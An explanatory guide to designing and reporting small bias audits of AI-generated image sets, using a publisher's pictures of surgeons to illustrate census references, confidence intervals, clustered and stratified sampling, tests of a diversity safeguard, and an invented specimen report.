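Naming the reference in advance isn't enough, because the publisher could still pick the attribute that made the set look best. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) fixed their random seeds, labelling questions, main outcomes and rules for failures before expanding *DefaultShift*, their comparison of slow image models with faster replacements.

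The rule for unclear pictures matters here because surgeons wear masks. If 12 pictures show women, 78 show men and 10 are unclear, women make up 13% of the clear pictures. Their share of all 100 could be anywhere from 12% to 22%.

The tolerance has to suit the sample size. The publisher could never meet a stricter tolerance of 5 points with 100 pictures, whatever the labels were, because the margin of error is about 7 points when the share is near 17%. Showing that the set was within 5 points of the reference would take more than 200 labels.

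### Matching the reference to the prompt

Mucher and colleagues chose a separate reference for every prompt in their 2026 audit of racial representation. Their prompts never mention race, but each contains a proxy, a detail linked to race in public statistics. They used occupations, surnames and places because American courts and agencies have long accepted such links as evidence in discrimination cases. For example, a bank that refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods may be discriminating by race without asking about it.

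The prompts were "A person who works as a [occupation]", "A person with the last name [surname]" and "A person from [geographic area]", each followed by the same request for an identity-card portrait. The team chose 50 examples of each proxy and generated 100 pictures per prompt with three models, which gives

150 × 100 × 3 = 45,000 pictures

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each person's apparent race. The team then compared each prompt's pictures with US Census figures for the people who do that job, have that surname or live in that place:

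distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Each p is a racial group's share of the pictures, and each q is its share in the census. A distance of 0.31 means that 31 of 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census.

| Average distance | FLUX.1-schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
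| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

All three models showed too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast had the largest shortage, with 172 people labelled Black in 15,000 pictures. Its share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where the real share was above 5%, including "A person from Baltimore". Imagen and FLUX showed too many white people, while Stable Diffusion showed too few. Stable Diffusion also showed too many Asian chief executives and too few Asian nail technicians.

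Surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 in all three models. The models did worse with names such as Charles, which many Black Americans share with white Americans. The team also measured how alike the pictures within each group were, which counting races would not have revealed. Pictures of Black people resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did.

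The published intervals are too narrow to show how precise the distances are for prompts of this kind in general. For FLUX, the overall interval runs from 0.309 to 0.320, but the distances varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.174. With 150 prompts, that spread gives a general interval of about 0.28 to 0.34. Stable Diffusion is still clearly further from the census than the other two, which are tied. Chance also inflates every distance. A model that matched the census exactly would score about 0.06 on average, because 100 pictures rarely match a target perfectly.

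The choice of reference affects the ranking too. Only the place prompts specify that the person is in the United States, so a model that answered "A person with the last name Chen" with people from around the world would score worse against an American reference. Mucher and colleagues note that a global reference would include many more Asian people, which would suit Stable Diffusion better. But that model also had the largest distance on the place prompts, where an American reference is clearly right, so the choice of reference doesn't fully explain its result.

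Outside the United States, the method needs local proxies and statistics. If a country's census doesn't record race, the audit has no reference for it, and American racial categories may not fit. For example, Gemini would have to label a Turkish surgeon as White, Asian or Other. The team doesn't argue that images should match the census, and leaves that decision to whoever uses the audit.

The publisher can borrow the basic idea of asking which real people a prompt describes and then looking for statistics about them. For "A surgeon at work in Turkey", a separate check of those 100 pictures needs a figure for surgeons in Turkey. "A surgeon at work" names no country, so the publisher has to choose which surgeons to compare the pictures with and give its reason. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *BiasIG*, a large benchmark with 47,040 prompts. They use American labour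 statistics for jobs and the world's population for everything else, and describe both as practical stand-ins rather than universal targets.

### Auditing the set or testing the model

The publisher's question is about 1,000 existing pictures, so labelling them all would answer it exactly. If the publisher labels only 100, it has to rely on random sampling. If 12 of those 100 show women, the labels alone prove only that between 12 and 912 of the 1,000 pictures do, because nobody has looked at the other 900. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking the answers of language models, separates such bounds from the much narrower interval that random sampling justifies. The first 100 files in the folder would not be a random sample, since they might all come from one day or one version of the prompt rewriter.

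To learn what the model tends to produce, the publisher would instead generate new pictures, and the result would apply to the prompts, settings and model version it used. This result can differ from an audit of the finished set. If the model often shows women in masks, and the publisher discarded pictures with masked faces, the set would contain fewer women than the model produces. The publisher therefore can't blame the model for an imbalance based on an audit of the set alone, or conclude that the set is balanced from a test of the model.

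### What 100 labels can show

Suppose the random sample contains 12 women. The textbook formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 100, this gives 5.6% to 18.4%. A 95% interval should contain the true share in 95% of repeated samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that the textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook method but mainly has tests with many questions in mind, so the two papers disagree less than their advice suggests.

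For 100 pictures, the Wilson interval is a better choice:

(np + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) ÷ (n + z²)

Here z is 1.96. The formula has roughly the same effect as adding four pictures to the sample, two with women and two with men, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. For 12 women in 100 independent pictures, it gives 13.4% ± 6.4 points, or about 7% to 20%.

This interval lies just inside the publisher's tolerance of 6.9% to 26.9%, so the set passes. The interval also rules out equal shares of women and men, but it can't show that the set has fewer women than the British profession, because the profession's 16.9% is inside it. Since the sample covers a tenth of a fixed set, a standard correction narrows the interval slightly, to about 7–19%.

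Halving an estimate's margin of error takes almost four times as many labels. For a share near 10%, a table in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) lists about 145 independent items for a margin of 5 points and 562 for a margin of 2.5.

Finding none of something is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the publisher generates 50 new pictures and none shows a Black surgeon. The textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. If the model's true share were 6%, the chance of seeing none would be

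0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%

A true share of about 6% is therefore still plausible. A quick rule is to divide 3 by the number of pictures.

The same result is more informative for a small finished set. If the publisher labelled 50 of its 100 Turkish pictures at random and found no Black surgeons, there would probably be no more than four in the whole set. If there were five, a random sample of 50 would miss them all only about 3% of the time.

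### Several pictures from one prompt

To test the model on surgeons in general, the publisher might write 20 prompts, such as "a heart surgeon at work" and "a surgeon repairing a broken leg", and generate five pictures for each. Pictures from the same prompt tend to be alike, so five of them give less information than five pictures from different prompts. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

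effective number of pictures = n ÷ design effect

B is the number of pictures per prompt. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is 0 if pictures from the same prompt are no more alike than pictures from different prompts, and 1 if they always have the same label. ρ would be slightly above 0.5 if four of the 20 prompts gave 60% women and the other 16 gave none.

With ρ = 0.5 and five pictures per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The 100 pictures carry the information of about 33, and the interval for 12 women widens to about 5% to 27%. It now extends beyond the tolerance at both ends. The same 100 labels give a better estimate if the publisher spreads them over more prompts:

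| Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Effective number | 95% interval for 12% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 7% to 20% |
| 50 | 2 | 67 | 6% to 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 33 | 5% to 27% |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 4% to 34% |

Luo and colleagues similarly found that one picture per prompt would have given nearly the same overall scores as the eight they generated.

Repeats are still useful for judging individual prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, reports that bias scores from one seed had a correlation of only 0.62 with scores from another, while the average of three seeds had a reliability of 0.83, and it recommends using at least three. The publisher also needs repeats to estimate ρ from its own pictures, so two pictures per prompt would be a reasonable compromise.

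Anglin also corrects for having few clusters, which here means few prompts. With 20 prompts, this correction widens the interval to about 4% to 28%. In her simulations of texts by different people, Wilson intervals with both corrections contained the true value about 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues had written that they knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method like this for grouped data, and recommended a Bayesian model. Anglin's results support the simpler method, but she tested it with a correlation of about 0.1, so it may work less well at 0.5.

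In one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring the grouping. Image researchers sometimes account for grouping by resampling whole groups. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps all the repeated outputs for each source image together when calculating its intervals, because treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

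The publisher doesn't need this correction for its finished set if it draws the 100 pictures at random from all 1,000. A test of a single phrase doesn't need it either, because 100 new pictures of "a surgeon at work" are independent if each starts from fresh noise and the service rewrites the prompt anew each time. However, the results of that test can't be extended to other phrases, such as "a heart surgeon at work".

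### Making sure a small group appears

A random sample of 100 would include only about ten of the Turkish pictures. If three of those ten showed women, the interval for the Turkish pictures would run from 11% to 60%. The publisher can instead use stratified sampling, dividing the set into parts called strata and sampling each separately.

Suppose it labels 50 pictures from each part and finds five women among the general pictures and 15 among the Turkish ones. The interval for the Turkish pictures is now about 19% to 44%. The sample contains 20% women, but that isn't the share in the whole set, because the Turkish pictures make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the set. The publisher has to weight each part by its real size:

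0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

Equivalently, each general picture stands for 900 ÷ 50 = 18 pictures and each Turkish one for 100 ÷ 50 = 2, so the set contains an estimated 5 × 18 + 15 × 2 = 120 women. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses weights of this kind to estimate error rates in 19,405 papers from a sample of 1,000.

Improving the estimate for Turkey makes the one for the whole set worse, and it is now about as precise as an estimate from 70 randomly chosen pictures. The publisher therefore has to decide which estimate matters more. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, gives more labels to parts that are large or varied. It allows a small pilot, but not the final results, to guide this allocation.

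The prompts can be used to find the Turkish pictures, but not to find pictures of a group such as older women. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that finding 500 members of a group that makes up 2% of a collection may require screening about 25,000 records. At the same 2% share, the publisher's set would contain only about 20 pictures of the group, and a random sample of 100 would include about two.

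A vision-language judge could reduce the number of pictures people need to label. It would sort all 1,000 pictures into "probably an older woman" and "probably not", and people would label a random sample from each pile. The judge's mistakes would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because people supply the labels and the publisher weights the results from each pile by the pile's size. The publisher must sample the second pile too, because it would contain any older women the judge missed.

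### Checking several attributes

With 100 labelled pictures, it is tempting to check everything. If the publisher tests ten unrelated attributes that all truly match their references, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Two common corrections use p-values. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Both corrections put the p-values in order and compare each one with a stricter limit than 0.05. In this invented example, the publisher has tested five attributes:

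| Attribute | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Age | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Skin tone | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Glasses | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Beard | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four results count as significant. Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, which leaves two. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts every result down to the last row whose p-value is within its limit, which leaves three. It allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to about 5% of the accepted results on average. Holm's method is better suited to claims the publisher will make in public, and Benjamini–Hochberg to choosing what to investigate further.

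The correction must cover every comparison the publisher made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to all of them before showing any results, so a user can't report only the convenient ones. If the plan names one main attribute in advance, the publisher can test that attribute at the usual 5% level and apply the correction to the rest.

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a p-value that wrongly assumes the pictures are independent. *Newer Is Not Fairer* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its ten tests, and the corrected p-value for the 57.6% share of men in historically female jobs was still about 2 in 10²¹. The uncorrected value is close to what 4,000 independent pictures would give, but these pictures show only ten jobs. If pictures of the same job had a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 pictures would give only as much information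 about historically female jobs in general as about 20 independent pictures. The finding is secure for those ten jobs, but much less so for others.

### Testing a safeguard

Suppose the publisher adds an instruction to show surgeons of different sexes and ethnicities. It can check whether more women appear, but it also needs to know what else has changed. The test compares images made with and without the instruction, using the same prompts, settings and model version. The plan names one attribute to check that the instruction doesn't mention, such as whether the surgeon is posing.

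The model version matters because even a faster version of the same model can have different defaults. Yin and colleagues compared 14 pairs of slow and fast models and found that colours the prompts didn't specify had shifted by very different amounts. Changes in standard quality scores explained less than 5% of the variation in these shifts. Luo and colleagues also found that three faster versions of SDXL had worse bias scores than the original.

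Attributes that a prompt or safeguard doesn't name can change a lot. Luo and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo for a tennis player and got 51% women. The share was 56% when the prompt specified a white player, 40% for a Black player, 35% for an East Asian player and 22% for a South Asian player. The paper describes only the last result as severely skewed, but the combined effect is also considerable. A safeguard that requested the four groups equally often would give

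(56 + 40 + 35 + 22) ÷ 4 ≈ 38% women

It would balance race and lose 13 points of women in the process.

Some side effects look like improvements. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared 600 pictures from an ordinary model with 600 from an adjusted one, and two people labelled them all. As a side effect of the adjustment, the share of young firefighters fell from 68.5% to 26.5%. The paper counts this as less bias, but whether 26.5% is better depends on how old real firefighters are. The scenery can change as well. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, asked for a successful man with his house and found that earlier methods for changing the man's race often changed the house too.

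The number of pictures needed depends on the smallest change the publisher wants to detect. Suppose 30% of surgeons pose without the safeguard, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 50%. For independent pictures, the number in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The publisher's 100 labels would cover only 50 pictures per arm, which reduces the chance of detecting the change to about 55%. With ten pictures per arm for each job, as in the pilot by Raza and colleagues, the share would have to rise from 30% to roughly 80% for the audit to detect the change.

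Pairing can reduce the labelling to a manageable amount. The publisher generates each pair of pictures from the same prompt and the same starting noise, then compares the two. If some prompts tend to produce posing surgeons in both arms of the test, that tendency cancels out. Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired pictures, about 45 pairs would be enough, or 90 labels in all. But the publisher won't know the correlation in advance, and many commercial services don't let users fix the noise. If the noise can't be fixed, the publisher would have to pair by prompt alone, which usually helps less.

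The people who label the pictures shouldn't know which arm each one comes from. The reviewers in *Governance by Evidence* similarly worked without seeing the automatic labels they were checking. If a service refuses some prompts in one arm, the publisher should compare only the prompts that produced images in both arms and report the refusals separately, much as *IMPLICIT-Bench* advises for comparisons between models.

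A simple yes-or-no attribute works best in a small test. If the publisher compared the full range of colours in the surgeons' clothes, chance alone would make the two arms look different. In simulations by Yin and colleagues with 64 pictures per side, a plain distance measure signalled a difference 98% of the time when there was none. The publisher can check the analysis by generating the arm without the safeguard twice and comparing the two batches. If the analysis finds a difference between them, the publisher shouldn't trust it to judge the safeguard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind, with two samples from the same model.

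Failing to find a change also doesn't show that the safeguard has no side effects. If 30% of surgeons posed in both arms, 90 pictures per arm would leave a margin of error of about 13 points on the difference. To conclude that posing hasn't changed much, the publisher has to decide beforehand how large a change it would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

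Even a real change in posing may occur only because the safeguard changes who appears. In the earlier example, posing rose from 38% to 56% only because the set had more women, who posed more often than men. To find out whether the safeguard changed how the model shows women, the publisher has to compare the women in pictures made with and without it. If women make up 12% of the pictures made without the safeguard, the publisher would need to generate about 750 pictures to get 90 women. A judge could pick out the likely women first, so that people only had to confirm those pictures and label the poses.

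## Reporting a small bias audit

The publisher has now labelled 100 of its 1,000 pictures of surgeons and has to write up the result so that people outside the company can judge it. "13% women" means little to readers who don't know which model made the pictures, who labelled them or what share the publisher was aiming for.

### The THUMB card

Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, propose a short format for planning and documenting audits of gender bias. They call it a THUMB card, for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias". It has five fields, and they published three completed cards. This is a condensed version of the one for public communication in media and health:

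| Field | Completed example |
|---|---|
| Context | Pictures for news, advertising and public information, where a large audience may learn from them who belongs in which role |
| Scenario and bias | "Patients in a waiting room" may show too many people of one gender. A request for a woman doctor encouraging vaccination may produce someone in another role, while the same request for a man produces a doctor |
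| Example of the harm | Generated pictures that show the problem |
| Possible harms | Missing groups, stereotyped roles, objectifying portrayals, less accurate pictures of women, and indirect effects on people's opportunities |
| Audit strategy | Compare the shares of women and men with a stated reference, check whether the model follows requests for women, test for links between gender and role, and report the prompts, settings and limits of the labels |

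A dataset's use determines which biases matter, and the harm each bias might cause determines what to measure. For example, if the worry is that women look less like experts, the auditor has to check their roles as well as count them. Luna and colleagues treat every harm as a hypothesis, because a skewed count doesn't prove that it harmed anyone.

A catalogue meant to help auditors choose a measure lists 38 methods from papers published between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 28 start by labelling people's gender. Three compare numerical representations of the pictures without labelling anyone, for example to test whether pictures of science resemble pictures of men more than pictures of women. The other seven examine how well the pictures serve some further purpose or how people and programs respond to them, for example whether a filter flags more pictures of women than of men as sexual.

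The use also determines how strict the audit should be. The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risk of their intended use, and the cards follow its tiers. Police sketches of suspects are high-risk, so their card includes all three groups of measures and repeated tests with different wordings and random seeds. Public communication is limited-risk. Classroom illustration is minimal-risk and needs only a light check. A completed card doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, and for the two lower tiers Luna and colleagues present bias audits as good practice, not as a legal duty. The publisher's textbook belongs in the lowest tier, but the publisher also plans to release the pictures for others to use, perhaps in public campaigns, so the limited-risk card is more suitable.

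The three published cards contain no results, and the five fields don't include one for a model version, a sample size or a count. The card can explain why the publisher measured something, but a separate report has to give the findings. Luna and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet tested the format in practice.

### Adding culture and geography

The published cards cover only gender, though the format could extend to other attributes. For its Turkish pictures, the publisher should add the prompt's language and the exact words that name the place. It should give a local reference, or state that none exists. If it counts markers such as minarets, it should list them and report how often each appears by subject. It should also describe its reviewers, including which part of the country they know and whether they still live there. Their comments and disagreements should appear alongside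 their average score.

The exact wording of a prompt matters because similar terms can produce opposite results. In December 2025, the British doctor Sati Heer-Stavert asked ChatGPT for headshots of "NHS" (Britain's National Health Service), "UK" and "US" doctors in a range of specialties, and kept the first picture from each new chat. According to BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics*, all eight "NHS" doctors appeared to be from ethnic minorities, while all eight "UK" doctors appeared white. In 2024, 58% of doctors on the UK specialist register identified as white.

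One picture per specialty can't show how ChatGPT usually depicts a British paediatrician. But a split of eight to none is very unlikely to be chance, so 24 pictures were enough to show that the wording mattered. Describing the prompts only as "British doctors" would have hidden the effect of the wording.

### What published audits leave out

An April 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues found that researchers often confuse bias with fairness. The survey defines bias as a measured imbalance and fairness as a standard that the pictures should meet. Naik's 2023 audit is presented as a study of bias, but by these definitions it is partly about fairness, because it uses American workforce statistics as its standard.

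Smith and colleagues also separate target fairness from threshold fairness. The first measures how far the pictures are from a target, such as equal shares, and the second also sets a tolerance for that distance, ideally one that allows for uncertainty. They think a target is enough for exploratory work, but that anyone who claims to have made a model fair needs a threshold. They name only two papers as clear examples of threshold fairness.

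The categories are hard to apply, even for the people who proposed them. The survey lists Naik's audit among the studies that have only a target, but later gives it as an example of threshold fairness. The audit reported that 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the workforce figures, so which category it belongs in depends on whether that 5% band counts as a pass mark. The publisher can avoid this ambiguity by stating in the report that its tolerance is a pass mark.

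Many audits also don't account for variation across prompts and random seeds, or for labelling errors, so readers can't tell a real gap from noise. The code for some methods of reducing bias isn't available either. The survey uses words such as "most" and "many" instead of counting the papers with each problem, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how common the problems are.

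### A specimen report

The publisher could attach this report to its card. Everything in it is invented except the British reference figure. The publisher has added an instruction to each prompt as a diversity safeguard.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | What share of the surgeons in the finished set look like women? |
| Model and dates | ExampleImage 2.1, 3–5 November 2026 |
| Prompts | "A surgeon at work" (900 pictures) and "A surgeon at work in Turkey" (100), each followed by "Show surgeons of different sexes and ethnicities" |
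| Revised prompts | Available for all 1,000 pictures. In the sample, 38 specify a man, 6 a woman and 56 neither |
| Settings | 1024 × 1024 pixels, standard quality, one request per picture. Users can't fix the starting noise |
| Refusals | 9 of 1,230 requests, including 6 of the 125 for Turkey |
| Exclusions | 221 pictures: 140 with more than one surgeon and 81 with visible errors, such as extra fingers. Nobody labelled these |
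| Sample | 100 of the remaining 1,000, chosen by a random number generator. 11 are from the Turkish prompt |
| Labellers | Two employees who had not written the prompts, working separately. A third settled disagreements |
| Agreement | First labeller: 12 women, 77 men, 11 unclear. Second: 12 women, 76 men, 12 unclear. Same label for 94 pictures, kappa 0.85 |
| Final counts | 12 women, 78 men, 10 unclear because of masks |
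| Main result | Women are 13% of the 90 clear pictures (95% Wilson interval 8% to 22%) |
| If all 10 unclear surgeons were women | 22% of 100 (15% to 31%) |
| Reference and tolerance | 16.9%, women's share of surgeons in the UK, with 10 percentage points either way (6.9% to 26.9%) |
| Second attribute | 6 of the 12 women and 20 of the 78 men are posing |

The data support three conclusions. Women's share is within the publisher's tolerance, because the whole interval for the clear pictures lies between 6.9% and 26.9%, but the report should add that the set might fail if most of the masked surgeons were women. The set is also far from an even split, since the interval stays below 50% even if every unclear surgeon counts as a woman. Finally, the prompt rewriter specified men much more often than women, by 38 to 6 in the sample.

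The publisher can't conclude that the safeguard works, because every prompt contained the instruction. Without it, the share of women might have been 2% or 30%. The publisher also can't conclude that the model shows 13% women when asked for a surgeon, because the publisher discarded 221 pictures without labelling them. Half of the women and about a quarter of the men were posing, but with only 12 women, the interval for the share of women posing runs from 25% to 75%, so the difference could be due to chance.

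### Small audits in medical journals

In 2024, Geoff Currie, George John and Johnathan Hewis published a study of how DALL-E 3 depicted Australian pharmacists. Cuevas Crespo reports in *Studies Reveal Gender and Ethnicity Biases in AI-Generated Images* that two reviewers labelled 30 pictures of individual pharmacists and ten of groups. Women made up 29.7% of the people shown, compared with 64% of the country's pharmacists, according to Charles Sturt University's *Generative AI creates gender bias* (2024). None of the people shown had dark skin, and all the pharmacists pictured alone were light-skinned men.

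Spennemann (2025) notes in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* that OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025, so nobody can repeat the study there. Readers can still check how such a study reached its figures if the researchers published enough detail.

All the women in the pharmacist study came from the group pictures, so the overall figure of 29.7% depends on how many groups the team requested. The same problem affects a sister study, *Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence When Representing Cardiologists* (Currie, Chandra and Kiat, 2024). Its 32 pictures of individual cardiologists all showed men. Its 12 group pictures showed 111 people, 20 of them women. Women were therefore 14% of all the people shown, which matches their workforce share of 13% to 15%. Giving the two kinds of picture equal weight would lower the figure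 to 9%.

The reference standard also changes within the paper. Currie and colleagues report no significant difference from the Australian workforce, yet in their abstract they call the result a gender bias in DALL-E 3. Both statements can be true only if the second relies on a different standard, such as equal shares, which they never set as their target. The survey describes this confusion between bias and fairness.

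The paper reports the prompts, the month of generation, the number of people in each category and the reviewers' agreement on each attribute, which was 100% for gender but only 60.8% for age. From the counts, a reader can reproduce the published 95% interval of 9.2% to 20.6% women. That interval treats all 143 people as independent, although 111 of them appear in just 12 group pictures. To correct for this, a reader would need the number of women in each group picture, which the paper doesn't give.

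It also prints only a few of the 44 pictures and none of the revised prompts, so readers can't relabel the set or check whether the prompts ChatGPT sent to DALL-E 3 specified men. Some details conflict. One table lists nine people aged 35 to 55 in a category with eight pictures, and the number of independent reviewers is three in the abstract but two in the methods, with a third to settle disagreements. These slips don't change the main result, but a file with one row per person would have let readers resolve them.

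Later audits report some of these things better. Hartley and Fisher (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, give the dates of generation and explain why they excluded 25 of their 1,200 pictures of specialist doctors, citing surgical masks, partial faces and heads that appeared as skull X-rays. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, list all their prompts and provide a completed STROBE checklist, a standard list of what to report in observational studies. They included all 4,400 of their pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive care staff. But they don't give agreement for each attribute, and they compare their results with earlier studies instead of workforce figures.

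Beldagli and colleagues report their results in enough detail for readers to check their claim that heads of department consistently had the highest proportions of men. In their table of single portraits, intensive care fellows, who are trainees, have the highest average proportion of men across the four models (79.5%), followed by heads of pain departments (78.5%). The three leadership roles are mostly male, but the data don't support a steady rise with rank.

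### Should the publisher release the pictures?

Publishing the pictures lets other people answer questions that the original audit didn't cover. Spennemann reused two public collections of DALL-E 3 pictures, 200 of women in cultural jobs and 230 of museum curators. The collections included the revised prompts. He checked 710 details that those prompts specified, such as glasses or age, and found that 15.6% of them were wrong in the pictures.

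The saved prompts also help show where a default comes from. For women in cultural jobs, 184 of the 200 revised prompts didn't specify an age, yet ChatGPT, which Spennemann used to label ages, placed 168 of the resulting women between 20 and 30. Their youth therefore probably came from the image model rather than the rewriter. Public data also make errors easier to fix. Spennemann's summary of the curators' ages lists 30 correct and 20 incorrect, which adds up to 50 rather than the stated 58, but anyone with the pictures can recount them.

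The argument against releasing the images is that they may spread the stereotypes they document. Currie, quoted by Charles Sturt University, warns that circulating such images could deter women and minorities from careers in medicine and pharmacy. Luna and colleagues cite research in which online images amplified gender bias. These concerns justify caution, but they are about images people see in ordinary life, and far fewer people visit a research archive than read a textbook. A greater danger may be that someone copies the archive into a training set without the accompanying explanation.

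One compromise is to publish a few examples with critical captions. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* does this, with a caption noting that the nurses are always women who comfort patients and never treat them. Hartley and Fisher suggest that teachers could use such pictures to discuss how people see female doctors. A few examples can illustrate a pattern, but readers can't use them to check a percentage, especially if the auditor picked the most striking ones.

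The publisher could instead release a table with one row per picture, containing the prompt, the revised prompt, the date, each labeller's answer and any reason for exclusion. Readers could then recalculate every share and the kappa, but they couldn't check the labels against the pictures or notice a stereotype that nobody had thought to label. For that, the publisher could give researchers the full pictures on request. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so researchers can confirm they have the original pictures.

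If the model is open, the publisher could release the model version, settings and random seeds so that others can generate very similar pictures. Once a provider retires a commercial model, the saved pictures may be the only evidence left, so the publisher should keep them even if it doesn't put them online.

Withholding the 100 labelled pictures would protect nobody, because the publisher is about to release them as part of its set. It is harder to decide what to do with the 221 pictures the publisher discarded and any that its Turkish reviewers find demeaning. It could release the prompts and labels for these and share the pictures only with people who want to check the audit.
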